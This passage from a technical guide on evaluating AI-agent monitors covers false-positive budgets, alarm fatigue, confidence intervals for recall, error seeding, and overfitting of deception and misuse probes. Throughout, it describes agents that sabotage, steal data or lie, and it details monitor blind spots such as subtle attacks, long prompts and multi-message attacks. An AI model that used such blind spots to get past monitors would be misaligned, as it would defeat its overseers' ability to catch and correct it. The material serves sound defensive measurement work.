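| | False-positive rate, 10,000 real actions | Missed, 52 real overeager actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
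|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first check | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Making the first check flag even more actions would gain little, because most of the recall is lost at the second.

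The first stage saves money. Suppose the quick check costs $0.001 per action and the careful one $0.02. With a million actions a day, running the careful check on all of them would cost $20,000 a day. Running the quick check on all of them and the careful one on the 8.5% it flags would cost about $2,700. The computing budget therefore limits how many false positives the first stage can produce, while the reviewers' time limits only how many actions the last stage can send them.

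This works only if the first stage can't raise an alarm by itself. In the combined detector that Felicia and colleagues tested, the text patterns could flag a step even if the language model didn't, so the model couldn't filter out many of the patterns' false alarms.

False alarms accumulate when detectors run side by side. Srivastava and Paul found that if they gave each of seven detectors its own 10% false-positive budget, the system would send 47% of innocent sessions to review. They instead set one threshold on the combined score. A company that adds a monitor for every new worry will also exceed its budget unless it recalculates the total false-positive rate.

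### Alarm fatigue

The calculation of 100 alerts a day assumed that reviewers read the hundredth as carefully as the first. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

There is now some evidence from people who supervise AI agents. In the experiment described earlier, paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the number of requests grew. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of ordinary permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified, and plans give people more to disagree with. About 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again"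 for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

Lowering the threshold can reduce the number of attacks a company notices, because reviewers get tired. At a threshold of 97, the invented monitor catches 60% of bad actions. If reviewers recognise 80% of those, end-to-end recall is 48%, assuming the company monitors everything. At a threshold of 90, the monitor catches 75%, but the same four people now have just over a minute for each alert. If they recognise only 40% of the bad actions they see, end-to-end recall falls to 30%. The developer can measure how often reviewers really recognise bad actions by planting known-bad cases among the alerts at different daily volumes.

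### Reviewing, blocking and waking someone

The same monitor may need several thresholds, because a false alarm costs different amounts depending on what happens next. For a million actions a day, the budgets might look like this:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Budget | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards | 12 minutes of a reviewer's time | 100 a day | 1 in 10,000 |
| Block the action | Usually one retry by the agent | 4,000 a day | 1 in 250 |
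| Wake a responder at night | Lost sleep, and less trust in the next alarm | 1 a month | 1 in 30 million |

Auto mode blocks 0.4% of innocent actions. Anthropic can accept this rate because the agent is told why an action was blocked and usually finds another way to do the job. If each block ended the session, about a third of sessions with 100 innocent actions would end early, assuming that false alarms are independent. Auto mode involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

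Blocking an innocent session can do more harm than sending it to review. Srivastava and Paul allowed their system to send 10% of innocent sessions to review but to block only 1%. A refused payment may prevent a customer from completing a purchase, while a review only takes up the reviewer's time.

Stopping an agent calls for a stricter threshold than flagging one of its actions. *Pre-Crime for Agents* found that false alarms clustered in particular episodes, so the rate per action did not show how many agents a threshold would stop. The study therefore set a separate threshold for episodes. At that threshold, the detector caught only 26% of the episodes with a leak by the time of the first leak, far fewer than at the threshold for reviewing single actions. A company that stops agents automatically should report recall at the threshold that stops them, even if its reviewers use a more sensitive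 one.

No threshold on a single score is likely to be good enough for deciding when to wake a responder. Confirming a false-positive rate of 1 in 30 million would take about 90 million innocent actions, or three months of the company's traffic. Requiring two flags, each with a rate of 1 in 10,000, would give a combined rate of 1 in 100 million only if their false alarms were independent. If both flags come from the same run, whatever caused the first false alarm may well cause the second. A flag from a different kind of monitor, or a direct check that a password file has left the company, is better confirmation.

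Waiting for confirmation can let an attack continue. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms, because acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. An AI agent that can copy a database in seconds may finish before the wait ends. The developer should therefore test the complete rule, including the wait, on planted cases.

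## Computing recall and its uncertainty

With the threshold fixed, the developer runs the monitor on the planted cases and counts the flags. If the monitor flags 92 of 100, measured recall is 92%. Another 100 cases made the same way would probably give a slightly different figure, so the developer should publish a range along with the percentage.

The usual range is a 95% confidence interval. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true recall. The textbook formula is

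p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is measured recall and n is the number of bad cases. For 92 of 100 it gives 87% to 97%. For 100 of 100 it gives an interval with no width at all, as if the monitor could never miss. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 cases, these supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, found that with fewer than 50 cases and a high true value, the share could drop to 60% or lower.

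The Wilson interval did much better in both sets of simulations. Its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If the monitor catches 92 of 100 planted examples, the formula gives an interval of 85% to 96%. It pulls the middle of the interval towards 50%, roughly as if the developer had added two caught examples and two missed ones, so the interval still has some width when the monitor catches every example.

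Only bad cases count towards n, so a test set of 10,000 transcripts with 100 bad ones gives a recall figure based on 100 cases.

Wilson intervals also show how precise some of the published figures are. Auto mode's monitor missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and the interval for that miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data thefts, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true miss rate for overeager actions could be about half the published figure or nearly twice it.

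### How many cases a claim needs

If a monitor catches all n cases, and the cases are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall is at least about

1 − 3/n.

A monitor with recall r catches n cases in a row with probability rⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 1 − 3/n. The rule of three uses this value as the lower bound on recall when the monitor misses nothing. Catching 300 of 300 cases therefore supports a recall of at least about 99%. This bound is one-sided, meaning the whole 5% risk of error is that recall is lower than claimed. The Wilson interval splits that risk between its two ends, so it gives a slightly lower bound of 98.7% for 300 of 300.

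A few misses are compatible with the same claims if the test is larger. These are the numbers of independent cases needed for 95% confidence:

| Claim | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Recall is at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Recall is at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Recall is at least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The developer has to choose the number of cases before the test. A developer who sees a miss and keeps adding cases until the result qualifies runs more than a 5% risk of making a false claim.

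A monitor also has to be considerably better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. With a true recall of 99.5%, it would catch all 299 cases only 22% of the time, and with 99.9% it would still fail about one test in four.

Often the developer just wants a reasonably narrow interval. Anglin calculates that if recall is about 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points on either side takes 145 bad cases, and to within 2.5 points takes 562. If recall is about 80%, estimating it to within 5 points takes 245. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases, so many cases are needed to establish a small difference between monitors.

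### Near-copies count for less

These numbers are valid only if each case gives new information. Planted cases often don't, because a generator can turn one template into dozens of transcripts that use the same trick with different file names. If the monitor misses one, it will probably miss most of the others.

Statisticians measure the similarity with the intra-class correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that lies between templates and not within them. It is 0 if cases from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the monitor always treats them identically. With B cases from each template, the effective number of independent cases is approximately

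n / [1 + ρ·(B − 1)].

Suppose the 100 cases came from 10 templates, with 10 cases each and a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so they are worth about 18 independent cases. Putting 18 into the Wilson formula widens the interval a great deal:

| Planted cases | Effective number | Interval for 92% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated cases | 100 | 85% to 96% |
| 50 templates, 2 cases each | 67 | 83% to 96% |
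| 10 templates, 10 cases each | 18 | 71% to 98% |
| 10 templates, 100 cases each | 20 | 72% to 98% |

The last row has ten times as many transcripts as the one above it, but its interval is hardly any narrower. A developer who wants a narrower interval needs more templates.

The 71–98% interval is still a little too narrow, because ten templates are too few to estimate the variation between templates accurately. Anglin recommends a further correction based on the number of groups, which here reduces the effective number to about 14 and widens the interval to 67–98%.

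A bootstrap also allows for the similarity. The developer draws ten templates at random from the ten, allowing repeats, computes recall on their cases, and repeats this a thousand or more times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In Anglin's simulations with 20 groups of about 30 cases, drawing whole groups produced intervals that contained the true value about 92% of the time. Also redrawing the cases within each group raised this to about 95%. Both versions included a small correction for results near 100%.

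The effect can be large. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studied how language models play strategy games, using many trials that shared a prompt and a game. Intervals that accounted for this overlap were typically 4.1 times as wide as ordinary Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for all the models together.

Near-copies also weaken the lower limit on recall that the rule of three gives. If 300 cases come from 30 templates with a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 independent cases, and a perfect score supports a lower limit of only about 95%. The developer has to estimate the correlation from another test, since a set with no misses has no variation to measure. A cautious developer can assume that the correlation is 1 and count templates instead of cases, which gives a lower limit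 of about 90%.

### The average depends on the mix

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of blatant attacks, 85% of moderate ones and 40% of subtle ones. In a test set that is 60% blatant, 30% moderate and 10% subtle, its recall is

0.6 × 99% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 89%.

With a mix of 10% blatant, 30% moderate and 60% subtle examples, recall is 59%, which is 30 points lower than the 89%. A confidence interval around the 89% would not show how much recall can change with the mix.

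Reporting recall separately for each stratum (a group of similar cases) avoids this problem, but each stratum has fewer cases. If the set of 100 contains 10 subtle attacks and the monitor catches 4, the interval for recall on subtle attacks is 17% to 69%.

A developer who has some idea of the real mix can reweight recall by multiplying each stratum's recall by its expected share of real cases and adding the results. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) describes a version of this method that Brown and Lipow used for software. Testers often choose inputs that put a program under stress, which makes it look less reliable than it will be in use. To correct for this, Brown and Lipow divided the possible inputs into regions, measured the failure rate in each and weighted it by how often inputs from that region would occur in real use. Farr objected that nobody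 could be sure the inputs within a region were equally likely to cause failures, and that the weights depended on subjective judgement. Both objections apply to attacks on a monitor, and the second is more serious there, because developers know even less about how often real sabotage will be subtle than software testers know about ordinary use.

Reweighting can also magnify noise. The variance of the reweighted figure is

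Σ w²·r(1 − r)/n,

where w, r and n are the weight, recall and number of cases for each stratum. If the developer has 60 blatant, 30 moderate and 10 subtle cases but expects real attacks to be 60% subtle, the reweighted 59% has a margin of error of about 19 points, because it depends mostly on ten cases. Building 10 blatant, 30 moderate and 60 subtle cases in the first place would cut the margin to about 8 points.

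The developer can instead report recall on the worst stratum, which here is 40%. This is the relevant figure if an attacker can choose the kind of attack and has some idea which kinds the monitor misses. An agent that deliberately sabotages its work, or a person misusing an agent, might use subtle attacks every time, and recall would then be 40% whatever mix the developer had assumed. If the agent can't complete subtle attacks, the relevant figure is recall on the moderate stratum. A weighted average is more informative for careless mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files, because the agent isn't choosing which kind to make.

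The lowest recall measured among many small strata exaggerates the monitor's weakness. If a monitor's true recall is 80% in each of ten strata, and each stratum has 20 independent cases, the lowest measured recall will average about 66%. The developer should retest the apparent worst stratum on fresh cases before publishing its recall.

### Error seeding and the faults nobody has found

Evaluators can also use recall on planted cases to estimate how much real misconduct the monitor has missed. The idea comes from error seeding, which Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s to estimate the number of bugs left in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (Rudner, 1977) traces it to the capture-recapture method that biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the tagged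 fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

In error seeding, the planted bugs replace the tagged fish. If testers find c of t planted bugs and also find f real ones, then

estimated number of real bugs = f × t/c,

estimated number still unfound = f × (t − c)/c.

Suppose a developer plants 100 cases of misconduct in a month's traffic and the monitor flags 80 of them. Reviewers confirm that 24 of its other flags are real misconduct. If the monitor also catches 80% of real cases, the traffic contained 24 × 100/80 = 30 real cases, and the monitor missed 6.

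The formula assumes that planted and real cases are equally easy to find. If planted cases are easier, it gives too low an estimate of the number missed:

| Actual recall on real cases | Real cases in the traffic | Missed | Estimate of the number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25 | 1 | 6 |
| 80% | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | 6 |

All four rows would look the same to the developer, who sees 80 planted cases and 24 real ones. In the last row, the monitor has missed six times as many cases as the estimate suggests.

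Farr called the assumption impossible to check, especially late in testing, when the easy bugs are gone and only very subtle ones remain. Software studies disagree about whether planted or natural bugs are easier to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* took 17 programs that different people had written for the same job and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. Planted errors could be made arbitrarily hard to find, but they weren't equally hard, and the programs' own errors also varied widely. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested 16 programs with eight fuzzers, tools that look for crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of inputs. Planted bugs were easier to find than natural ones, judged by median time to discovery. Earlier, Andrews and his colleagues had found that bugs planted by hand were harder to find than natural ones,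 so a developer can't assume that the estimate errs in a particular direction.

Rudner points out that differences in difficulty can make the estimate too low or too high. It will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone, because testers are then in effect sampling only the easier ones. In one of Rudner's invented examples, a program has 200 hard errors and the tester finds none of them, so the tester has no basis for estimating their number. The estimated total can still be correct if the planted errors have the same mix of difficulty as the real ones. But a developer who knew that mix for real attacks would already know much of what the test is meant to measure.

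Small counts also make the estimate imprecise. In another of Rudner's examples, 25 errors are marked, and a tester finds 25 errors, including 4 marked ones. The estimated total is 156, with a 90% interval from 88 to 328. If 7 of the 25 errors found had been marked, the estimate would have been 89.

When the monitor finds no real cases, the formula gives an estimate of zero. The chance that the monitor would miss every case, if a given number had occurred, is more informative. If recall on real cases is 80% and two independent cases occurred, the monitor would miss both only 4% of the time, so a month with no findings is good evidence against two or more. With 40% recall, it is good evidence only against six or more. OpenAI's five months without a case of the highest severity could be interpreted this way if somebody knew the monitor's recall on real cases of that kind.

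A related method needs no planted cases. Two testers search the same program separately, and the overlap between their findings replaces the planted bugs. Rudner notes that if the testers use different techniques, the overlap may be too small, which makes the estimated total number of bugs too high. With monitors, the two searchers might be the monitor and the company's employees, and the estimate can then be too low. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missed cases, even though the employees may have noticed only obvious misconduct.

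Capture-recapture can also estimate how many kinds of attack a test has left out. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

estimated number of kinds ≈ S + Q₁²/(2·Q₂),

where S is the number of kinds seen so far, Q₁ the number seen in exactly one sample and Q₂ the number seen in exactly two. Suppose twelve experts each list five ways an agent could sabotage a project. Their lists contain 40 different ideas, of which 24 appear on one list, 12 on two and 4 on three. The formula suggests at least 24²/(2 × 12) = 24 more ideas that nobody listed.

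The result is a lower bound, and it covers only ideas that experts like these might have produced. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar estimate and gives the same warning, that it covers only what one sampling process has not yet drawn, not everything that exists. The calculation is still an easy check on a set of attack plans. If most ideas appear on only one list, the developer should ask more people for ideas before generating hundreds of transcripts.

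### A threshold that is itself an estimate

The intervals so far treat the threshold as fixed. But "60% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01%" depends on a threshold that the developer estimated from a sample of innocent cases, and a different sample would have produced a different threshold.

Take the invented monitor from the previous section, and suppose the developer has 10,000 independent innocent cases. For a 1% rate, the threshold is the 100th-highest innocent score, and for 0.01% it is the highest. The table shows how far the true false-positive rate could be from its target, and what recall would be at that rate:

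| Target rate | Innocent cases at or above the threshold | Likely true rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 85% to 87% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% | 71% to 78% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.04% | 33% to 69% |

This uncertainty adds to the uncertainty from the planted cases. It hardly matters at 1%, but it is large at 0.01%, and planting more cases would not reduce it.

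The developer can combine the two sources of error with a bootstrap that redraws the innocent cases, resets the threshold, redraws the planted cases by template, and computes recall again. The bootstrap works poorly when only a few scores from innocent cases determine the threshold, so the last row calls for a larger innocent sample.

The developer can also set the threshold at a fixed number, such as 97, and report recall at that threshold. The ordinary interval is then correct for recall, but the false-positive rate is now an estimate and needs its own interval.

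### A monitor that changes its mind

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a monitor may flag a transcript in one run and pass it in the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing tests of language models, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Suppose a monitor always flags 80 of 100 planted cases and flags each of the other 20 half the time. Its recall averages 90%, but two runs on the same cases will typically differ by about 3 points. A developer who changed the monitor's instructions between the runs could easily mistake that difference for an improvement.

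Running the monitor several times on each case and averaging the results reduces the noise. It doesn't create new cases, though. The earlier formula for attack plans and runs applies here too, with cases in place of plans. If V is the variance between cases and W the average variance between runs of the same case, the standard error with n cases and m runs of each is

√(V/n + W/(n·m)).

In the example V is 0.04 and W is 0.05:

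| Runs of each case | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 2.0 points |

Treating five runs of 100 cases as 500 independent cases would give a standard error of 1.3 points, which is lower than any number of runs on those 100 cases could achieve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends repeated sampling, with standard errors that account for related items. It advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to reduce the variance. This would also mean testing a slightly different monitor from the one in use.

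A developer should count a case as caught when any of five runs flags it only if its live monitor also runs five times on every transcript and acts on a single flag. Scoring this way raises recall in the example from 90% to over 99%, and the developer would have to measure its false-positive rate in the same way.

When comparing two monitors, the developer should run both on the same cases several times and compare their scores on each case. Hard cases then lower both scores, so the comparison usually needs fewer cases than testing each monitor on different cases would.

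### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for the random variation from drawing these planted cases rather than others from the same process, but not for differences between planted cases and real ones. The developer can make the interval as narrow as they like by planting enough cases, and recall on real attacks may still lie far outside it.

The developer can at least show how much an assumption about that difference would matter. Let d be the share of real attacks that are unlike anything in the planted set, and suppose the monitor catches the rest at the measured rate r. It might catch none of the unfamiliar attacks or all of them, so recall on real attacks lies between

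(1 − d)·r and (1 − d)·r + d.

If r is 92% and d is 20%, the range is 74% to 94%. Using the two ends of the Wilson interval instead of 92% widens it to 68% to 97%. The 20% has to be chosen by judgement, and readers may prefer another value. Even with 10,000 independent planted cases, the range would be 73% to 94%, so most of the width comes from the 20%.

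## Keeping the monitor from learning the test

A confidence interval is valid only if nobody has shaped the monitor around the planted cases. In practice, developers test a monitor, read its misses and change it, so its recall on those cases can rise even if it gets no better at catching anything else. This is called overfitting, and it can happen in at least four ways:

| What happens | Symptom |
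|---|---|
| The developer trains the monitor on cases from the generator that also wrote the test | High recall on that generator's new cases, much lower recall on another source's |
| The developer rewrites the monitor's instructions until the test set passes | Recall on the test set rises with each revision but stays flat on cases kept aside |
| The developer tries many monitors on one set and keeps the best | The winner's recall drops on fresh cases of the same kinds |
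| The monitor picks up accidental marks of planted cases, such as style, file names or length | It flags benign twins too, and recall falls when someone removes the marks |

### Training and testing on the same sources

Developers often split their cases at random, tuning the monitor on some and testing it on the rest. The monitor is then tested on new cases from sources it was already tuned on. Developers can instead reserve all the cases from some sources for testing.

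*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two methods on detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it. On three other models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

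The drop was larger on some datasets. Mosscap consists entirely of attempts to extract a password, so accuracy on it equals recall. The probe caught 99.5% of these attempts when its training data included other Mosscap examples and 79.4% when it didn't, though the two tests used different samples.

Part of the explanation is that 11 of the datasets contained only malicious or only innocent prompts, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But the problem also affected datasets with both kinds of prompt. On five of those, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, and none closed the gap.

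How much the developer leaves out of training also matters. Two of Fomin's datasets contained plainly harmful requests. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when one was left out of training and 44.6% when both were, so the higher figure depended on training with a similar dataset. A developer who holds out one sabotage template but tunes the monitor on a near-copy of it will get a similarly inflated result.

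The developer should therefore keep everything that shares a goal, a template or a generator with the test cases out of the training data. This can be a large part of the collection. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 28 families of examples, and made 19 of them by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. If they held out only one of those 19, the training data would still contain 18 families built the same way.

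A change in the length of the input can do as much damage as a new kind of attack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. These are some of their results:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% |
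| Same design, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Redesigned probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% |

An attention probe learns which parts of a prompt to give the most weight. The first version missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long prompts, and tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed this. It also flagged almost none of the long innocent prompts, so part of the problem may have been a threshold chosen on short prompts. Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, did nearly as well without the added cost, but it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages.

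Another risk is that published test sets can end up in the training data of the model used as a monitor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails, which are models that classify prompts as safe or harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of about 1,300 prompts from public collections, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

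These figures measure accuracy, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with roughly 62% of the public ones. This difference accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop from 51% to 25%. It flagged only about a fifth of the harmful public prompts, so the change of mix alone would have lowered its accuracy to about 27%. The same calculation puts Qwen3Guard at about 91%, so the mix can't explain its drop.

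Young suspects some guardrails were trained on the public prompts but says this can't be proven. The new prompts may also have been harder, since their author could have favoured styles of attack that seemed likely to work.

### Rewriting the instructions and choosing a winner

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* tested how far developers can improve a monitor by tuning it on synthetic transcripts. The researchers tried 15 sets of instructions with three models, picked the best combination for each of two synthetic collections, and tested both on 7,500 agent runs in working software environments. They measured the area under the ROC curve at false-positive rates below 20%, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. The two combinations scored 0.853 and 0.866.

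The researchers then read the winners' mistakes and revised the instructions by hand. They also had programs rewrite the instructions. With one exception, these revisions brought no significant gain on the 7,500 runs, and some versions did worse. By the end of three rounds of manual revision, fixing one kind of failure was causing new ones. The same methods did help when they started from a one-line instruction. They stopped helping once the easy improvements had run out and the revisions started to fit quirks of the synthetic transcripts.

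However, a flat score on held-out cases does not always mean overfitting. When the researchers tuned a monitor on 1,000 other runs from the test environments, it scored only 0.81, so unrealistic transcripts can't be the only reason the monitors stopped improving. The evidence in the transcripts may have been too weak, or the models may have been unable to use it.

Choosing the best of many monitors inflates measured recall even if nobody rewrites any of them. Suppose 20 monitors all have a true recall of 80%, and a developer tests each on the same 100 independent cases. The standard error of each score is 4 points, so luck alone will typically give the best one a score of about 87%. Its recall on fresh cases would still average 80%. The excess is smaller if the monitors tend to miss the same cases.

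The remedy is to choose a monitor using one set of examples and measure it on another. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set, which is a set of examples reserved for this choice. They then measured that version's error on a test set drawn from different sources. Another of the 100 versions often did much better on the test set, so choosing by test error would have made the probes look better than they were.

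Testing a monitor on separate examples is not enough if they come from the same source as the examples used to choose it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets and chose the best overall probe using 50 examples from each of three of them. The researchers kept those examples out of the test, but the chosen probe's results on these three datasets are still weaker evidence about unfamiliar deception than its results on the other seven. Fomin's held-out figures for the three additional models have a similar weakness, because Fomin used accuracy on the held-out datasets to choose which layer of each model to read.

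### Accidental marks

An agent instructed to misbehave can leave traces of the instruction that a monitor learns to recognise. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring*, successful monitors sometimes relied on code comments or names where the agent mentioned making its behaviour "subtle". A monitor should flag such comments, but real attacks may contain fewer of them.

Probes for deception have a more serious version of this problem. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They trained another on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie or tell the truth, then tested both probes on richer scenarios. In the first training set, the instruction alone reveals the label, so the probe could learn to detect the instruction and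 ignore whether the answer is true.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested these probes and several others. They gave language models personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, asked factual questions and collected the false answers. They got the true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. In the first test, each answer kept its original instructions, so "You are a staunch flat-earther" appeared only with false answers. In the second, they put the true and the false answers after the same persona instruction, so the two were matched like a planted case and its benign twin. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

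| Probe and training examples | Persona instruction with false answers only | Same instruction with both |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructed honesty | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Cooney, follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cundy, true and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| New probe by von Klinski's team | 0.980 | 0.976 |

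An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true and false answers in the wrong order. The Cundy probe still performed well, presumably because its training examples also used the same instructions for true and false answers. However, the second test changed more than the instruction. A true answer from a flat-earther is unexpected and goes against the persona, and a probe might react to either property.

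To separate these explanations, von Klinski and colleagues wrote questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, and the exception had ranked answers the wrong way round in the original persona test. The Cundy probe scored 0.032, which shows that a probe can pass one check for accidental marks and fail another. The new probe scored a perfect 1.000, but its training data included wrong answers that obeyed instructions. That score therefore mainly confirms that the training worked, and the probe's result on the personas is better evidence.

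In other retests, success also depended on how the new setting differed from the old one. Kretschmar and colleagues used their collection *Liars' Bench* to test lie detectors in varied settings, and found that probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues can fail to carry over to new settings. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on flattery and on cases where the user expected a false answer.

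Some marks are easy to remove. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on plainly worded pairs of examples failed after trivial changes. Adding versions in four other styles to the training data made the probes work on styles that weren't in that data. But one type of probe still detected instructions to deceive, whether or not the model followed them.

Benign twins are the most direct way to check whether a text monitor has learned the test. If tuning raises recall from 75% to 95% but also raises the share of twins flagged from 5% to 30%, the monitor has probably learned to flag something the planted examples share with their twins. Twins are harder to produce for live runs with hidden side tasks than for edited transcripts, because an agent without the side task may go about its work differently and produce a transcript that differs in other ways too.

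### A worked example: 96% or 71%

Suppose a developer has 40 attack families. The monitor's team tunes it on cases from 30 of them and never sees the other 10. For the final test, the developer uses 300 new cases from the 30 familiar families and 200 cases from the 10 unfamiliar ones. The developer also runs the original version of the monitor, from before any tuning, at the same false-positive rate:

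| Cases | Recall before tuning | Recall after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The cases used for tuning | 74% | 99% |
| New cases from the 30 familiar families | 74% | 96% |
| Cases from the 10 unfamiliar families | 68% | 71% |

A random split would have given only the 96% figure. Because that is just 3 points below recall on the tuning cases, the developer might have concluded that the monitor wasn't overfitted. Recall on the unfamiliar families was 71%, which is 25 points below the 96%. Six of those points were there before tuning, because the unfamiliar families were slightly harder. The other 19 came from tuning, which raised recall by 22 points on familiar families but by only 3 on unfamiliar ones.

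Before accepting the 71%, the developer should check whether wrong labels in the unfamiliar families explain some of the misses. *Did you lie?* (2026), the source of the Cooney probe, found wrong labels in one existing test of lie detectors. It also found evidence that some models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

The monitor's published recall should be 71%, because a real attack is unlikely to follow a template that the developer tuned on. The 96% should appear beside it, labelled as recall on familiar families. If half of real attacks were of familiar kinds, recall would be about 84%, but nobody knows the actual share. The 96% may be more accurate for ordinary mistakes that recur in known forms, such as deleting the wrong files. Recall could also be lower than 71%, because attacks that nobody on the team imagined could be harder to catch.

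The 71% is also imprecise. With 20 cases from each of 10 families and a correlation of 0.5 within families, the 200 cases give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval runs from 49% to 86%. Spreading the same number of cases over 40 unfamiliar families would narrow it to 59–81%, but the developer can't use families held out for measurement to improve the monitor.

### Sealing and renewing the test

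Holding out families works only while the people tuning the monitor don't learn how it does on them. The safest arrangement is a sealed set that someone outside the monitor's team keeps and runs once per release. That person gives the team the recall figure and its interval, but not the transcripts or the verdicts on individual cases. The team then can't tell whether a weak monitor or a faulty case caused a miss, so that person also has to check the misses for broken files and missing outputs.

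Even a single overall score can guide the tuning if the team sees it often enough, because the team will keep revisions that raise it, including those that raise it by luck. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork and colleagues, discusses Freedman's paradox, in which a researcher starts with many variables that are pure noise, keeps the ones that happen to correlate with an outcome and tests those again on the same data. The relationship will often look statistically significant.

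Dwork and colleagues' solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the sealed data. The analyst submits a result from the tuning data. If the sealed data give roughly the same result, the program repeats the analyst's figure. If they don't, it returns the sealed result with random noise added and deducts one query from a fixed allowance. The analyst therefore learns little about the sealed data except when the tuning data have been misleading.

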